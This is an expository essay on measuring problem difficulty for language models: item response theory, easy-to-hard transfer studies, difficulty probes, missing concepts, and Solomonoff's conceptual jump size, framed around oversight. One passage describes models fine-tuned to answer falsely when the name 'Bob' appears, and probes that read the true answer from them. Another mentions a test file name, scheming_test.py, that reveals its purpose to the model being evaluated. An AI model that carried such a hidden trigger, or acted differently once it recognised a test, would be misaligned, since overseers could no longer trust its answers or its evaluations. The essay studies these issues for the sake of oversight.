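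Raw failure rates can mislead when different solvers attempt different problems. A hard problem may look easy if only strong solvers tried it. *Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the solvers' abilities and the problems' difficulties together from a table of who solved what. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, which Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, write as:

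P(solver *i* solves problem *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ)))

Here θᵢ is the solver's ability and *b*ⱼ is the problem's difficulty. When the two are equal, the solver has a 50% chance of solving the problem. An ability one unit above the difficulty gives a 73% chance, two units above gives 88%, and one unit below gives 27%. Fitting the model means finding abilities and difficulties that make the observed results likely.

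Kordi and colleagues treated language models as the students. For each of six benchmarks, they collected the results of more than 4,300 models from a public leaderboard. The benchmarks had between 756 and 12,032 questions each. If every solver has attempted every problem, the Rasch model ranks the problems in the same order as their raw failure rates. It also places problems and solvers on a common scale, but it doesn't show what makes a problem hard.

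The formula also assumes that each solver has one ability and each problem one difficulty, so a problem that is easier than another for one solver must be easier for all of them. More elaborate versions add a chance of guessing correctly, or let some problems separate strong and weak solvers more sharply than others do, but they usually keep a single ability per solver.

Kordi and colleagues tried several of these versions and went back to the simplest. The version with the most parameters placed questions that no model could answer near the middle of the difficulty scale, and adding a guessing parameter gave some easy questions high difficulty scores. They report that the simplest version had lower error and gave more interpretable scores. These are reasonable grounds for choosing it, but they then assume a single dimension without testing for one.

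When Kordi and colleagues recomputed the ranking from random subsets of the language models, some containing only a quarter of them, the new rankings had correlations of at least 0.998 with the original. But the ranking would be just as stable if the questions tested two unrelated skills, because with thousands of models, each random subset would contain about the same mix.

### Two reviewers who disagree

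Suppose two code reviewers, Ada and Ben, each look at a memory bug and a data race. Ada finds the memory bug and misses the race, while Ben does the opposite. One such reversal is weak evidence, because even if the reviewers were equally able and the bugs equally hard, with a 50% chance of success each time, this exact pattern would occur on average once in 16 tries.

Now give them twenty bugs of each kind:

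| | Memory bugs found | Data races found |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Ben | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

No single scale of ability fits these results. Explaining the results on memory bugs requires Ada to be more able than Ben, while explaining the results on races requires the reverse. The best-fitting Rasch model gives both reviewers the same ability and all the bugs the same difficulty, so it predicts about 10 successes out of 20 for each reviewer on each type of bug. The chance of 18 or more successes in 20 fair coin tosses is about 1 in 5,000, and the table contains two such results. The same conflict arises in any model where a more able solver has a better chance on every problem.

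Programs can show the same pattern. In some problems, each constraint requires an odd or an even number of its variables to be true. Standard search programs can take exponentially long on these problems, while Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for systems of linear equations, solves them quickly. But Gaussian elimination can't handle ordinary 3-SAT problems, even easy ones that a search program solves at once.

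Repeated reversals would show that at least two abilities affect the results. Multidimensional item response theory can represent this by giving each solver several abilities and each problem a weight for each ability. But reversals don't show what the abilities are. Ada may lack a concept that she needs for data races, or she may know the concept and be out of practice.

A lack of reversals is also only weak evidence that the problems are alike. If all the reviewers had learned about both kinds of bug in the same course, the best reviewers would probably be good at both. A single scale would then fit well even though the two kinds of bug are quite different. Language models trained on similar internet text may resemble these reviewers, so checking for reversals is more informative when the solvers have different backgrounds.

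### What goes into one score

Cui and colleagues looked for the causes of such scores. They fitted the Rasch model to the answers of thousands of language models, then showed another language model sets of easy and hard questions and asked it to explain the difference. They selected the explanations that best predicted difficulty on held-out questions.

One of their datasets was GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic word problems. The table below gives four of the explanations. The last column shows how the average increase in difficulty would affect a solver who would otherwise have a 50% chance of solving the problem.

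| Explanation | Share of questions | Average increase in difficulty | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate results feed into later calculations | 51% | 1.5 | 18% |
| The solver must derive a rate, ratio or percentage | 9% | 2.0 | 12% |
| The solver must set up and solve an equation | 4% | 1.4 | 19% |
| The reference answer is wrong | 1% | 3.7 | 2% |

The first explanation is close to a structural axis, because the number of intermediate results in a problem can keep increasing. Setting up an equation is a different method from doing one calculation after another. A wrong reference answer is a grading error rather than a property of the problem, since a solver who gets the problem right is marked wrong. All four raise the same difficulty score, and wrong reference answers raise it most.

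With 40 explanations, Cui and colleagues accounted for 37% of the variation in difficulty on new GSM8K questions, 58% on a set of logic puzzles, and only 9% on Winogrande. Winogrande is a test of everyday reasoning in which the solver works out which person or thing a sentence refers to.

They also edited questions to check that the explanations described causes. One question asked for the total cost of shorts, pants and shoes, and the edit added shirts with their own price. Edits meant to make GSM8K questions harder lowered the average accuracy of a panel of language models from 45% to 30%. Edits meant to make questions easier raised it from 26% to 58%. So structural growth, such as adding the shirts, can make a problem harder. This doesn't show that structural growth is the main difference between the easy and hard questions in the original set.

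How well length tracks difficulty also depends on the dataset and on how length is measured. Kordi and colleagues compared their difficulty scores with several other measures, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The number of solution steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty on GSM8K but −0.08 on the hardest level of MATH, the collection of competition problems. Using only the hardest level narrows the range of problems, which tends to weaken correlations, but the length of the answer in characters still had a correlation of 0.56 with difficulty on the same problems.

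School grade was also a poor guide to difficulty. One third-grade science question was about what happens to a rolling ball when it is pushed in the direction it is already moving. It ranked in the hardest tenth of its dataset, and two models with over 70 billion parameters got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the effects of a dam ranked in the easiest tenth.

### Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

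Hase and colleagues compared seven measures of difficulty, including school grade, expert rating, the number of reasoning steps and how badly smaller models did. Whichever measure was used, models were less accurate on the harder questions. But the measures correlated only weakly with one another, so which questions count as hard depends a good deal on the measure.

They then asked how much of the benefit of hard training data a developer could get from easy data. For this they defined the *supervision gap recovered*:

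(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions. "Easy" is the accuracy after training on easy data, "Hard" is the accuracy after training on hard data, and "Unsupervised" is the accuracy with no examples. If these are 58%, 60% and 50%, training on hard data adds 10 points and training on easy data adds 8, or 80% as much.

In the main experiments, Hase and colleagues put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt of Llama-2-70B, an open model from 2023. The test questions covered school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, general knowledge, and GSM8K. Easy examples usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. Easy data did better than hard data in some cases, such as when hard data cost twice as much to collect, or when 20% of the hard labels were wrong compared with 10% of the easy ones.

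Recovery fell when the difference in difficulty became large. On college-level questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%. Results on GSM8K also looked worse when the researchers fine-tuned the model instead of prompting it. Hard GSM8K problems had 6 to 11 steps and easy ones had 2 or 3, so this was one of the cases closest to growth along a structural axis.

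Ten examples of school science can't teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues think the examples draw out knowledge the model already has, and don't claim to have taught it new skills. They also checked that the examples do more than show the format of the answers. Trivially simple prompts in the right format did not account for the results, and the difficulty of the examples still mattered.

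Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, studied knowledge that a model has but doesn't report. They fine-tuned models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained simple classifiers to read the right answer from the models' internal activity, using only easy questions without "Bob". On hard questions with "Bob", the best method recovered 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful results. But the definition of "hard" varied by dataset. Addition problems were hard if the smaller of the two numbers was large, while the difficulty of judging whether one sentence implies another was based on a language model's performance. The best method recovered similar shares of the gap, 81% on addition and 86% on sentence implication, although only the addition ranking was clearly based on the problems'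 structure.

Sun and colleagues trained models to write solutions and evaluators to estimate whether a solution's steps, its final answer or both are correct. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so they expected the evaluators to generalize better to hard problems. They trained the evaluators on levels 1 to 3 of MATH and used them on problems from all five levels.

One way to use an evaluator is weighted voting. Suppose six of a model's ten solutions give the answer 12 and four give 15. Majority voting picks 12. If the evaluator gives each of the six a score of 0.1 and each of the four a score of 0.4, the totals are 0.6 and 1.6, so weighted voting picks 15.

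Evaluators trained on easy problems improved the results, especially on levels 4 and 5. With an evaluator and 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on a test set covering all levels. Majority voting over 256 solutions gave at most 46.0% for models of this size trained only on easy problems, though the comparison isn't exact because the numbers of solutions differ. Sun and colleagues also used an evaluator to train a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, and it reached 34.0%. In some cases, training with labels from easy problems alone beat training on all levels. The supervision gap recovered would then exceed 100%, which is one reason Sun and colleagues didn't use that measure.

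The experiments show that an evaluator can be useful on problems harder than those it trained on. They don't identify what changes between level 3 and level 5, since the levels are ratings that come with the dataset.

Kordi and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They sorted each of six datasets into ten equal bins by difficulty, then fine-tuned seven models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families on one bin at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped less the further a test bin was from the training bin, and on distant bins the models sometimes did worse than before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects, models trained on the easiest bin did well on neighbouring bins but much worse from the middle of the scale upwards. Training on hard bins didn't reliably help with easy questions either.

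### How far the methods explain the disagreement

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different quantities. Suppose a model gets 70% of hard questions right before training, 71% after training on hard data and 70.8% after training on easy data. Easy data recovers 80% of the supervision gap, but Kordi and colleagues would record the same result as a gain of 0.8 points, which is close to nothing.

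The two studies also started from different models. Hase and colleagues mainly used a base model, which has had pretraining but no fine-tuning, and examples can help such a model a lot. Kordi and colleagues used models that could already follow instructions, so examples had less room to improve them and more room to make them worse.

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse for reasons unrelated to difficulty. When Kordi and colleagues trained on the solutions supplied with MATH, every model got worse. For the study, they used correct solutions written by language models instead. The style of the solutions evidently mattered, and it may explain some of the losses on the other datasets. Putting ten examples in a prompt can't cause this kind of damage, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

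Kordi and colleagues point to the difficulty measure as one explanation. If school grade is a poor guide to what models find hard, a "hard" test set chosen by grade will contain many questions that are easy for models, and transfer to it will look better than it should. Kordi and colleagues also used ten bins instead of two or three groups, which let them test larger differences in difficulty. Both are plausible, but the choice between human and model-based measures can't be the full explanation, because Hase and colleagues also tried a score based on smaller models' performance and their main result still held.

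None of these studies changed one factor at a time, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed. A useful next study would keep Kordi and colleagues' ten bins, use prompts instead of fine-tuning, and report both the raw gain and the supervision gap recovered. Both groups found that transfer weakens as the difference in difficulty grows, so they disagree less than they first appear to.

The shared finding that transfer weakens as the difficulty gap grows doesn't show whether the difficulty is structural, because the decline could arise in two ways. Harder problems might simply be longer, and the model might have learned a method that fails at greater lengths, as transformers do on many tasks outside C-RASP. Or the harder bins might contain different kinds of problems, to which fewer of the learned methods apply.

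### Difficulty as a direction inside a model

Several groups have found that a language model's activations contain information about how hard a problem is. Activations are the lists of numbers that the model's layers produce as it reads the problem, one list per layer. A *linear probe* multiplies each number in a list by a weight and adds up the results. If the sum predicts a quantity such as difficulty, that quantity is linearly readable, and the weights define a direction in the space of activations.

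Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models. Where difficulty scores were based on human results, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation with the scores of 0.88 for American mathematics competitions and 0.81 for programming contests. The correlation was only 0.58 for GSM8K, whose scores were based on language models' results. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent human difficulty better than difficulty for other models. However, the human-based and model-based scores covered different problems, so the difference in correlation could come from the problems instead.

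As one model's test accuracy rose during reinforcement learning on mathematics, the probe for human difficulty became more accurate and the probe for model difficulty became less accurate. The two scores apparently don't measure quite the same thing, though people would call both "difficulty".

The direction that probes use to read difficulty doesn't depend much on the language of the problem. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, translated about 4,000 competition problems into 20 languages. In one Llama model, probes reached an average correlation of 0.82 when trained and tested in the same language, and 0.78 when tested in a different one. The probes therefore probably didn't rely on English phrasing. They could still have relied on the topic, the notation or the numbers, all of which survive translation.

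Researchers can also look for difficulty in the path a model's activations take, rather than along a single direction. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues, 2026) tracked the activations while a model wrote out its solution, and measured how many independent directions were needed to describe their path. Harder problems required more directions. For the largest of three models, a score based on this number ranked a random hard problem above a random easy one 96% of the time, although the test used only 86 problems.

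A linear probe can find a direction in a model's activations that tracks difficulty even when difficulty combines several properties of problems. Suppose a dataset mixes sums of different lengths with topology questions. The activations contain *d*, the number of digits in a problem, and *t*, which is 1 for topology and 0 otherwise. If the difficulty score is *d* + 3*t*, a linear probe can read it perfectly. A sum with six digits and a topology question containing three digits both score 6. Moving along the probe's direction may therefore mean adding digits or changing the subject, and a guarantee for longer sums would cover only added digits.

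Researchers have also changed activations along the difficulty direction. When Lugoloobi and Russell pushed a small mathematics model towards "easy", it solved more problems. In one example, the unmodified model repeated the same word until it ran out of space, while the modified one wrote code and reached the right answer. The problem was the same in both cases, so the direction influences how the model goes about answering it.

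Attempts to locate the parts of a model that track difficulty have had mixed results. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yin and colleagues, 2025) identified several attention heads, the units that gather information from earlier positions, that responded differently to easy and hard problems in a Qwen model. Strengthening some of these heads and weakening others changed the probe's estimate of difficulty in the expected direction. In a stricter test with a separately trained probe, adjusting the chosen heads to make problems seem easier lowered the estimate by 0.135, but adjusting randomly chosen heads lowered it by 0.370. The chosen heads did better than random ones in a related model, but Lee and colleagues found no clear pattern of heads in a Llama model.

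### Problems that people have already solved

All the training and testing studies above use problems with known answers, because otherwise nobody could mark the results. People wrote and solved these problems, and in many cases published them, along with textbooks that explain the ideas involved. The concepts are therefore probably in the models' pretraining data, even when they are missing from the easy labelled examples. A problem that needs an idea found in neither is a quite different case.

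Hase and colleagues say they can't rule out that the models had memorized some of the test questions. They suggest using private test sets, or questions collected after the models' pretraining data. That would help with memorization, but a new question can still rest on old ideas. Next year's mathematics competitions will contain problems that no current model has seen, but contestants will solve most of them with methods that have been in textbooks for decades. Hase and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply where no amount of human effort produces reliable labels, such as in unsolved scientific questions.

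Item response theory can't rank problems against each other if none of the solvers gets any of them right, because the data show only that the problems are beyond the solvers' abilities. They all have the same failure rate, whether they need a longer proof or a new idea. An open research question can't even be scored, because without a known answer nobody can record who solved it.

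## What it means for a problem to need a concept absent from training

Difficulty scores don't distinguish a longer solution from a new idea, so we need a definition that doesn't depend on them. A *missing concept* is an idea that a feasible solution needs and that the stated training data does not contain. Whether a problem needs one therefore depends on how long the solver can search and which training data we specify.

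### Three ways to be without a concept

Saying that a solver "doesn't have the concept" can mean three things, which partly resemble the types of creativity that the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished.

The solver may have no way to express the concept. For example, C-RASP, the small programming language from the theory of length generalization, has no program that decides whether a string of any length contains an even number of *a*'s. Writing one would require adding an instruction to the language.

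The solver may be able to express the concept, but only at prohibitive length. If no string has more than a million *a*'s, a C-RASP program can test whether the number of *a*'s is even by checking it against every odd number up to a million, which takes 500,000 cases. The same test takes one line in a language that has an instruction for "even".

A solver may also know the concept but not think of using it. Take a plain grid of 8 by 8 squares and cut off two opposite corners. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover the 62 squares that remain? Trying out arrangements doesn't help. But if we colour the grid like a chessboard, every domino covers one black square and one white one. The two missing corners had the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other, and the dominoes can't cover them all. Anyone who has seen a chessboard knows the colouring,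 but it's hard to think of using it here.

A hint is enough to help a solver with the domino puzzle. If a concept takes 500,000 cases to spell out, someone has to define it once and name it. If the language can't express the concept at all, only changing the language will help. By the definition above, the domino puzzle has no missing concept if the training data includes chessboards, but a solver can fail it as completely as a problem that does have one.

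Inexpressible procedures are not much of a concern for systems that can write programs, because any general-purpose programming language can express every procedure a computer can carry out. The case is less clear for concepts such as *dog* or *electron*, since nobody has found a good way to build most of them out of simpler ones.

### Absent from the labels or from all the data

Suppose a code reviewer has learned about use-after-free bugs from labelled examples, all in single-threaded programs. None of these examples contains a data race, which requires at least two threads running at once. If the reviewer is a language model, its pretraining text almost certainly includes many explanations of data races. The concept is then absent from the labelled easy problems but present in the pretraining data.

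In this situation, the labels only have to get the model to use a concept it has already learned, which is how Hase and colleagues explain the success of their easy examples. This can still fail, because the easy labels also fit a simpler rule, "flag any read that comes after the release in the code". A reviewer that follows this rule gets every training example right but passes a data race as safe. Because people have written about data races, the supervisor can remedy this by asking a specialist, adding a few labelled races to the training set, or mentioning races in the instructions. The supervisor can also test the reviewer on races that people have already found and fixed.

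If the concept is absent from the pretraining data as well, the model has to build it. Some critics doubt that language models can do this, arguing that the models cannot form new axioms. Even if a model succeeds, its supervisors may be unable to tell, because they don't have the concept either, and an evaluator trained on their labels will have the same limitation. For example, physicists in 1880 would probably have marked special relativity wrong. Supervisors also can't fix this by adding labeled examples of the concept, because nobody knows how to write them.

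In an intermediate case, somebody knows the concept but no training text contains it, perhaps because the discovery is too recent or a company has kept it secret. The model lacks the concept as completely as in the previous case, but a supervisor who can reach someone who knows it can still get good labels.

A model may also fail to learn a concept that is in its pretraining data. A concept that appears in one obscure report among trillions of words may leave almost no trace in the model.

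### The objection that new concepts are combinations of old ones

A skeptic could reject the idea of a missing concept and argue that a "new concept" is only a combination of known parts that nobody had tried. Einstein explained special relativity in existing words and mostly existing mathematics, and every new program is a sequence of old instructions. On this view, all difficulty comes from length or from combining known parts, so Premise 2 is true after all.

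A small set of concepts can be combined to form many others. At a 2005 symposium, recorded in *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (Niyogi and Snedeker, 2005), the psychologist Jean Mandler proposed that infants start with about 16 innate notions of space and motion. She built a baby's first concept of an animal from three of them: an animal starts moving by itself, reacts to other things without touching them, and moves rhythmically.

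The philosopher Jerry Fodor spoke at the same symposium and argued for a more radical conclusion, that nobody ever learns a concept. His original argument, from 1975, has three steps:

1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about it and confirm the hypothesis.
2. Nobody can learn a primitive concept in this way, because stating the hypothesis already requires the concept.
3. Most concepts are primitive, meaning that they are not built from other concepts.

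It follows that people don't learn most of their concepts. Critics mostly attacked the third step, so Fodor offered a version without it. Suppose someone learns the concept *bachelor* by confirming that bachelors are unmarried men. To consider this hypothesis, the learner has to think about being an unmarried man. But Fodor says that anyone who can think about that already has the concept *bachelor*. So people can't learn even the concepts that have definitions.

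Fodor added that a concept can be neither learned nor innate, since experience might trigger it by a process other than learning, much as a young bird imprints on its mother. Still, *End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025) points out that his arguments apply to words like "carburetor" and to future inventions. Few people accept this, but Laurence and Margolis admit in *Radical Concept Nativism* that it has been hard to say exactly what is wrong with the argument.

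In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, the psychologist Susan Carey (2014) rejects the view that all learning is a choice between hypotheses. She argues that plenty of learning involves no such choice, as when people memorize phone numbers or an animal avoids an unfamiliar food after eating it and getting sick. She also denies that new concepts always consist of old ones joined by logic. Her case studies include the origin of the whole numbers and fractions, and how children come to distinguish weight from density. In her account of counting, children first memorize the number words as a list, with little idea of what most of them mean, and later use the list to work out the meanings. She calls this Quinean bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

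Neither Fodor nor Carey supports the skeptic. Fodor originally argued that most concepts have no parts, and Carey accepts this for most concepts that have their own word. They disagree about whether people can learn such concepts. The skeptic's case is stronger in mathematics and programming, the fields that matter most for bugs and proofs, because people there normally introduce new concepts by defining them in terms of old ones.

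The philosopher Georges Rey distinguished the concepts a person can use now from those the person could eventually come to use, and called the second group "possessed". Carey replied that this kind of possession is "unproblematic, but empty". Every infant would possess the concept *quark*, because some infants grow up to be physicists. The skeptic's claim has the same weakness in these fields. The solution to any programming problem is some sequence of known instructions, but a supervisor can't tell from this whether a model will find the sequence before the deadline.

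The theorems about new combinations don't help the skeptic much either, because they assume a particular form of combination. When a learner needs a new definition, that form isn't given, and neither are the parts to combine.

### Pigeons, holes and new variables

We can test the skeptic's claim with the pigeonhole principle, which is that *n* + 1 pigeons cannot fit into *n* holes if each needs its own. People see this by counting, but a search program for satisfiability problems has to work with true-or-false variables, one for each statement of the form "pigeon 1 is in hole 2". With three pigeons and two holes, there are six variables and nine constraints. Three constraints require each pigeon to be in some hole, and six require that no two pigeons share one. The program has to show that no setting of the variables meets all nine.

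Many such programs in effect use a rule called resolution. It takes two constraints that disagree about one variable, drops that variable and joins what is left. For example, suppose we know that

- pigeon 1 is in hole 1 or in hole 2, and
- pigeon 1 is not in hole 1, or pigeon 2 is not in hole 1.

Whether or not pigeon 1 is in hole 1, it follows that pigeon 1 is in hole 2 or pigeon 2 is not in hole 1. By repeating such steps, resolution can eventually derive a contradiction from any set of constraints that has no solution.

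Resolution can eventually solve pigeonhole problems, but Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, showed that the shortest proofs grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. Nordström and de Rezende (2023), in *Lecture 20*, present the result as an exponential bound and sum it up by saying that resolution "has no clue how to count".

Stephen Cook had already found a way around this in 1976, in *A short proof of the pigeon hole principle using extended resolution*. Extended resolution has the same rule but also lets the proof define new variables as abbreviations. Cook's proof reduces each problem to a smaller one. If four pigeons did fit into three holes, we could remove the fourth pigeon and move any other pigeon in hole 3 to the hole the fourth had left. The remaining three pigeons would then fit into holes 1 and 2. Repeating this step would fit two pigeons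 into one hole, which the constraints forbid.

The new variables describe where the pigeons are after each round. "Pigeon *i* is now in hole *j*" means that pigeon *i* was already in hole *j*, or was in the hole that closed while the departing pigeon was in hole *j*. For 100 holes, the proof defines 333,300 new variables, which a computer can handle easily. The length of Cook's proofs grows as *n*⁴. *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle* (Grosof, Zhang and Heule, 2022) gives proofs, also made by hand, whose length grows only as *n*³.

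The skeptic is right that each new variable is a combination of old ones, so we could replace it by its definition everywhere. But each definition contains three variables from the round before, so after 20 rounds, writing out a single variable in full takes 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, occurrences of the original ones. Resolution without any new variables needs exponentially long proofs, so a solver that uses resolution could do without the concept in principle but not in practice.

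This holds for resolution, where a line can only be variables or their negations joined by "or". Buss (1987), in *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle*, showed that Frege systems, where a line can be any formula of "and", "or" and "not", have polynomial-size proofs of the principle without a rule for defining new variables. So whether a solver needs new definitions for the pigeonhole principle depends on the language it uses.

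The example also shows that growth along a structural axis can create the need for a missing concept, so bigger problems and problems that need new concepts can overlap. With five pigeons and four holes, there are 20 variables and about a million settings, which a computer can check one by one. With 41 pigeons and 40 holes, there are 1,640 variables and far too many settings to check. The larger problem has the same form and follows the same rule, but solving it in a realistic amount of time requires a concept that the smaller one did not. A developer could train a solver on small cases, see perfect scores, and not notice that its method cannot solve large ones.

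### Conceptual jump size

A solver that can define new variables still needs a way to choose which ones to define. Cook and Grosof's team chose theirs by hand, but a program would have to search for them. Ray Solomonoff, who helped found the mathematical theory of inductive inference, proposed a measure of how long such a search takes.

Suppose a machine assigns every candidate solution a probability, based on what it has learned. It sets a time limit and tests each candidate for a share of that limit proportional to the candidate's probability. If nothing works, it doubles the limit and starts again. The method comes from Leonid Levin. Solomonoff notes in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (1986) that if a correct solution has probability *P* and takes time *T* to generate and test, the machine finds a solution in less than 2*T*/*P*.

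Solomonoff called *T*/*P* the *conceptual jump size* of a problem, which *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI* describes as a measure of how hard the problem is for a particular machine. Because *P* changes as the machine learns, the same problem can be a large jump early in training and a small one later.

Suppose a machine has 100 operations, assigns them equal probability at every step, and takes one second to test a candidate. If the solution is three operations in the right order, its probability is 1/100³, or one in a million. The conceptual jump size is then a million seconds, about 12 days.

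Now suppose that one of the three operations isn't among the 100, and the machine has to build it from four that are. The full solution then has six known operations, so its probability is 1/100⁶. The search takes about 10¹² seconds, or some 32,000 years. If somebody defines the new operation and adds it to the list, the machine has 101 operations to choose from, and the search takes about 12 days again.

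The measure puts all three ways of being without a concept on one scale:

| What the solution needs | Probability | Conceptual jump size |
|---|---|---|
| Three known operations | 1 in 10⁶ | 12 days |
| Two known operations and one built from four others | 1 in 10¹² | 32,000 years |
| The same, after the machine has learned the new operation | 1 in 1.03 million | 12 days |
| Three known operations, one of which has a probability of only one in a million on this kind of problem | 1 in 10¹⁰ | 320 years |
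| An operation that no combination of known ones can produce | 0 | Infinite |

People can thus take hundreds of years to solve a problem when they know the operation it needs but don't think to use it. Solomonoff's design accounts for this. The part of his machine that assigns probabilities has to find operations that are often useful and learn in which contexts to use each one.

Past experience can greatly shorten a search. In one of Solomonoff's examples, a test takes a millionth of a second and the solution has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, so the jump size is more than 300 years. If the machine finds patterns in its earlier solutions that let it describe the new one in half the length, the probability rises to 10⁻⁸ and the jump size falls to 100 seconds. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) similarly proposes that AI agents should use data to learn structure that reduces the time they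 need to solve new tasks.

The choice of easy problems matters for the same reason. Suppose the machine first gets a problem whose whole solution is the missing four-operation concept. Its jump size is 100⁴ seconds, or about three years. If the machine keeps the result as a new operation, the harder problem takes another 12 days. This one intermediate problem reduces the total from 32,000 years to a little over three. An easy training set without such a problem could be just as large and well labelled but not help the machine find the concept.

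Solomonoff recommends arranging training problems so that each jump is small enough for the machine to make. If a jump is too large and the trainer can't divide it up, Solomonoff suggests simplifying the problem, giving related problems as hints, or, as a last resort, programming the new function into the machine. All of these methods require a trainer who knows the concept, and for an open research question there may be no such person.

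### What the calculation leaves out

The example with 100 operations assumes a blind search, but real solvers can often tell that a partial solution is promising. If the machine could confirm each of the six operations separately, it would need at most 600 trials, or ten minutes. Most problems lie between these extremes.

The example also assumes a single solution. Solomonoff calls the jump size an upper bound because the machine may find a faster solution than the one the trainer had in mind. The search time also depends on hardware, since a million machines working in parallel would finish the 32,000-year search in 12 days.

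For a language model, nobody can list the operations or read off their probabilities. Solomonoff expected the same of any sufficiently intelligent machine. The trainer would then have to treat it like a human student and infer what it has learned from which problems it solves easily. So the jump size can explain why a missing concept makes a problem hard, but we can't yet calculate it for a particular model and bug.

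For supervision, the most important assumption is that one second of testing always gives the right result. Suppose instead that the test wrongly accepts one bad candidate in a million. A search through a million candidates will turn up about one false solution, which a supervisor can examine by hand. A search through 10¹² candidates will turn up about a million false solutions along with the right one. The check therefore has to be more reliable the further a model has to search for a new concept, and the problems that oversight targets don't have a reliable check.

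### Stating a vocabulary and a budget

Whether a problem needs a missing concept depends on a vocabulary and a search budget. The vocabulary is whatever the stated data can teach the solver to use, and the budget is the time and computing power available. A problem needs a missing concept if the solver can't find a solution within the budget using the vocabulary alone, but could if someone added the right definition. With a budget of one year, the machine with 100 operations needs a missing concept for the six-operation problem but not for the three-operation one.

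The choice of search budget can affect whether a problem counts as needing a new concept, but often it doesn't. For the six-operation problem, the answer is the same for every budget between 12 days and 32,000 years. For large pigeonhole problems, the gap between search times with and without the definition is even wider. When the gap is small, say ten days with the definition and twelve without, the answer does depend on the exact budget, but then the answer matters little.

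Some disagreements about whether a problem needs a new concept disappear once people say which training data they mean. Someone who says that a data race needs a new concept may be thinking of the labelled examples, while someone who denies it may be thinking of the pretraining data. Both can be right. A supervisor needs to know whether the concept is missing from the labelled examples, which shows what the labels fail to cover, and whether it is missing from the pretraining data, which shows whether the model could have learned it there.

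The file name scheming_test.py, which reveals a test's purpose to the model taking it, is easier to classify in these terms. Any large body of pretraining text contains the ideas that information can leak and that files have names, so the fault is a short combination of concepts from that text. It is hard to find because information could leak in countless ways and nothing in the code draws attention to the name. In this respect it is most like the domino puzzle. A reviewer told to list everything the tested model can see would have a good chance of finding it.

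## Experiments that compare larger, combined and differently solved problems

Researchers who write their own problems can control how the test problems differ from the training problems. They can make the test problems larger, combine two trained skills, or require a different method. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes all three comparisons with mathematics problems.

The comparisons use Margaret Boden's account of creativity, which distinguishes three forms (*Computer Models of Creativity*, 2009). Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in a new way, exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an existing style of thinking, and transformational creativity changes the style itself. The National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010) describes the deepest cases as thoughts the person could not have had before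 the change.

### How OMEGA builds its tests

OMEGA generates problems from 40 templates in arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic. Each template has a setting for size, such as the number of digits or the number of rows in a matrix.

An *exploratory* test makes the problem larger. The model trains on counting the rectangles that the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon can form, and is then tested on a polygon with 12 sides.

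A *compositional* test combines two skills the model practised separately. One training problem is to find the greatest common divisor of 21,385 and 2,961, and another is to find the roots of a polynomial. The test problem is to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, *x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 and *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4.

A *transformative* test looks like the training problems but calls for a different method. In training, the model counts the five-letter words it can spell with three *c*'s, two *a*'s and two *t*'s. It can treat words with one, two and three *c*'s as separate cases. In the test, the words have *n* letters, and there are *n* − 1 copies each of three letters. The number of cases now grows with *n*, but the model can instead take all 3ⁿ possible strings and subtract the three that would need *n* copies of one letter, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

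The type of a test problem depends on the training set. The question about rectangles in the 12-sided polygon also appears among OMEGA's compositional tests, where the training set contains rotated polygons and letter patterns. The same question is therefore a larger problem for one model and a combined problem for another.

Sun, Hu and colleagues trained two Qwen models, each with 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Each training set had 1,000 problems from the two lowest size levels. The main exploratory test used 100 problems from level 3. The other two types of test had only 20 to 50 problems per setting, so one problem can move the score by 2 to 5 percentage points.

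### Larger problems

Training helped most with logic puzzles about who lives in which house, which are made larger by adding people and attributes. The model's accuracy started at 30%. Training added 61 points on new puzzles of the trained sizes and 53 points on larger ones. In geometry, where accuracy started below 15%, training added 31 points on new problems of the trained sizes and 8 points on larger ones.

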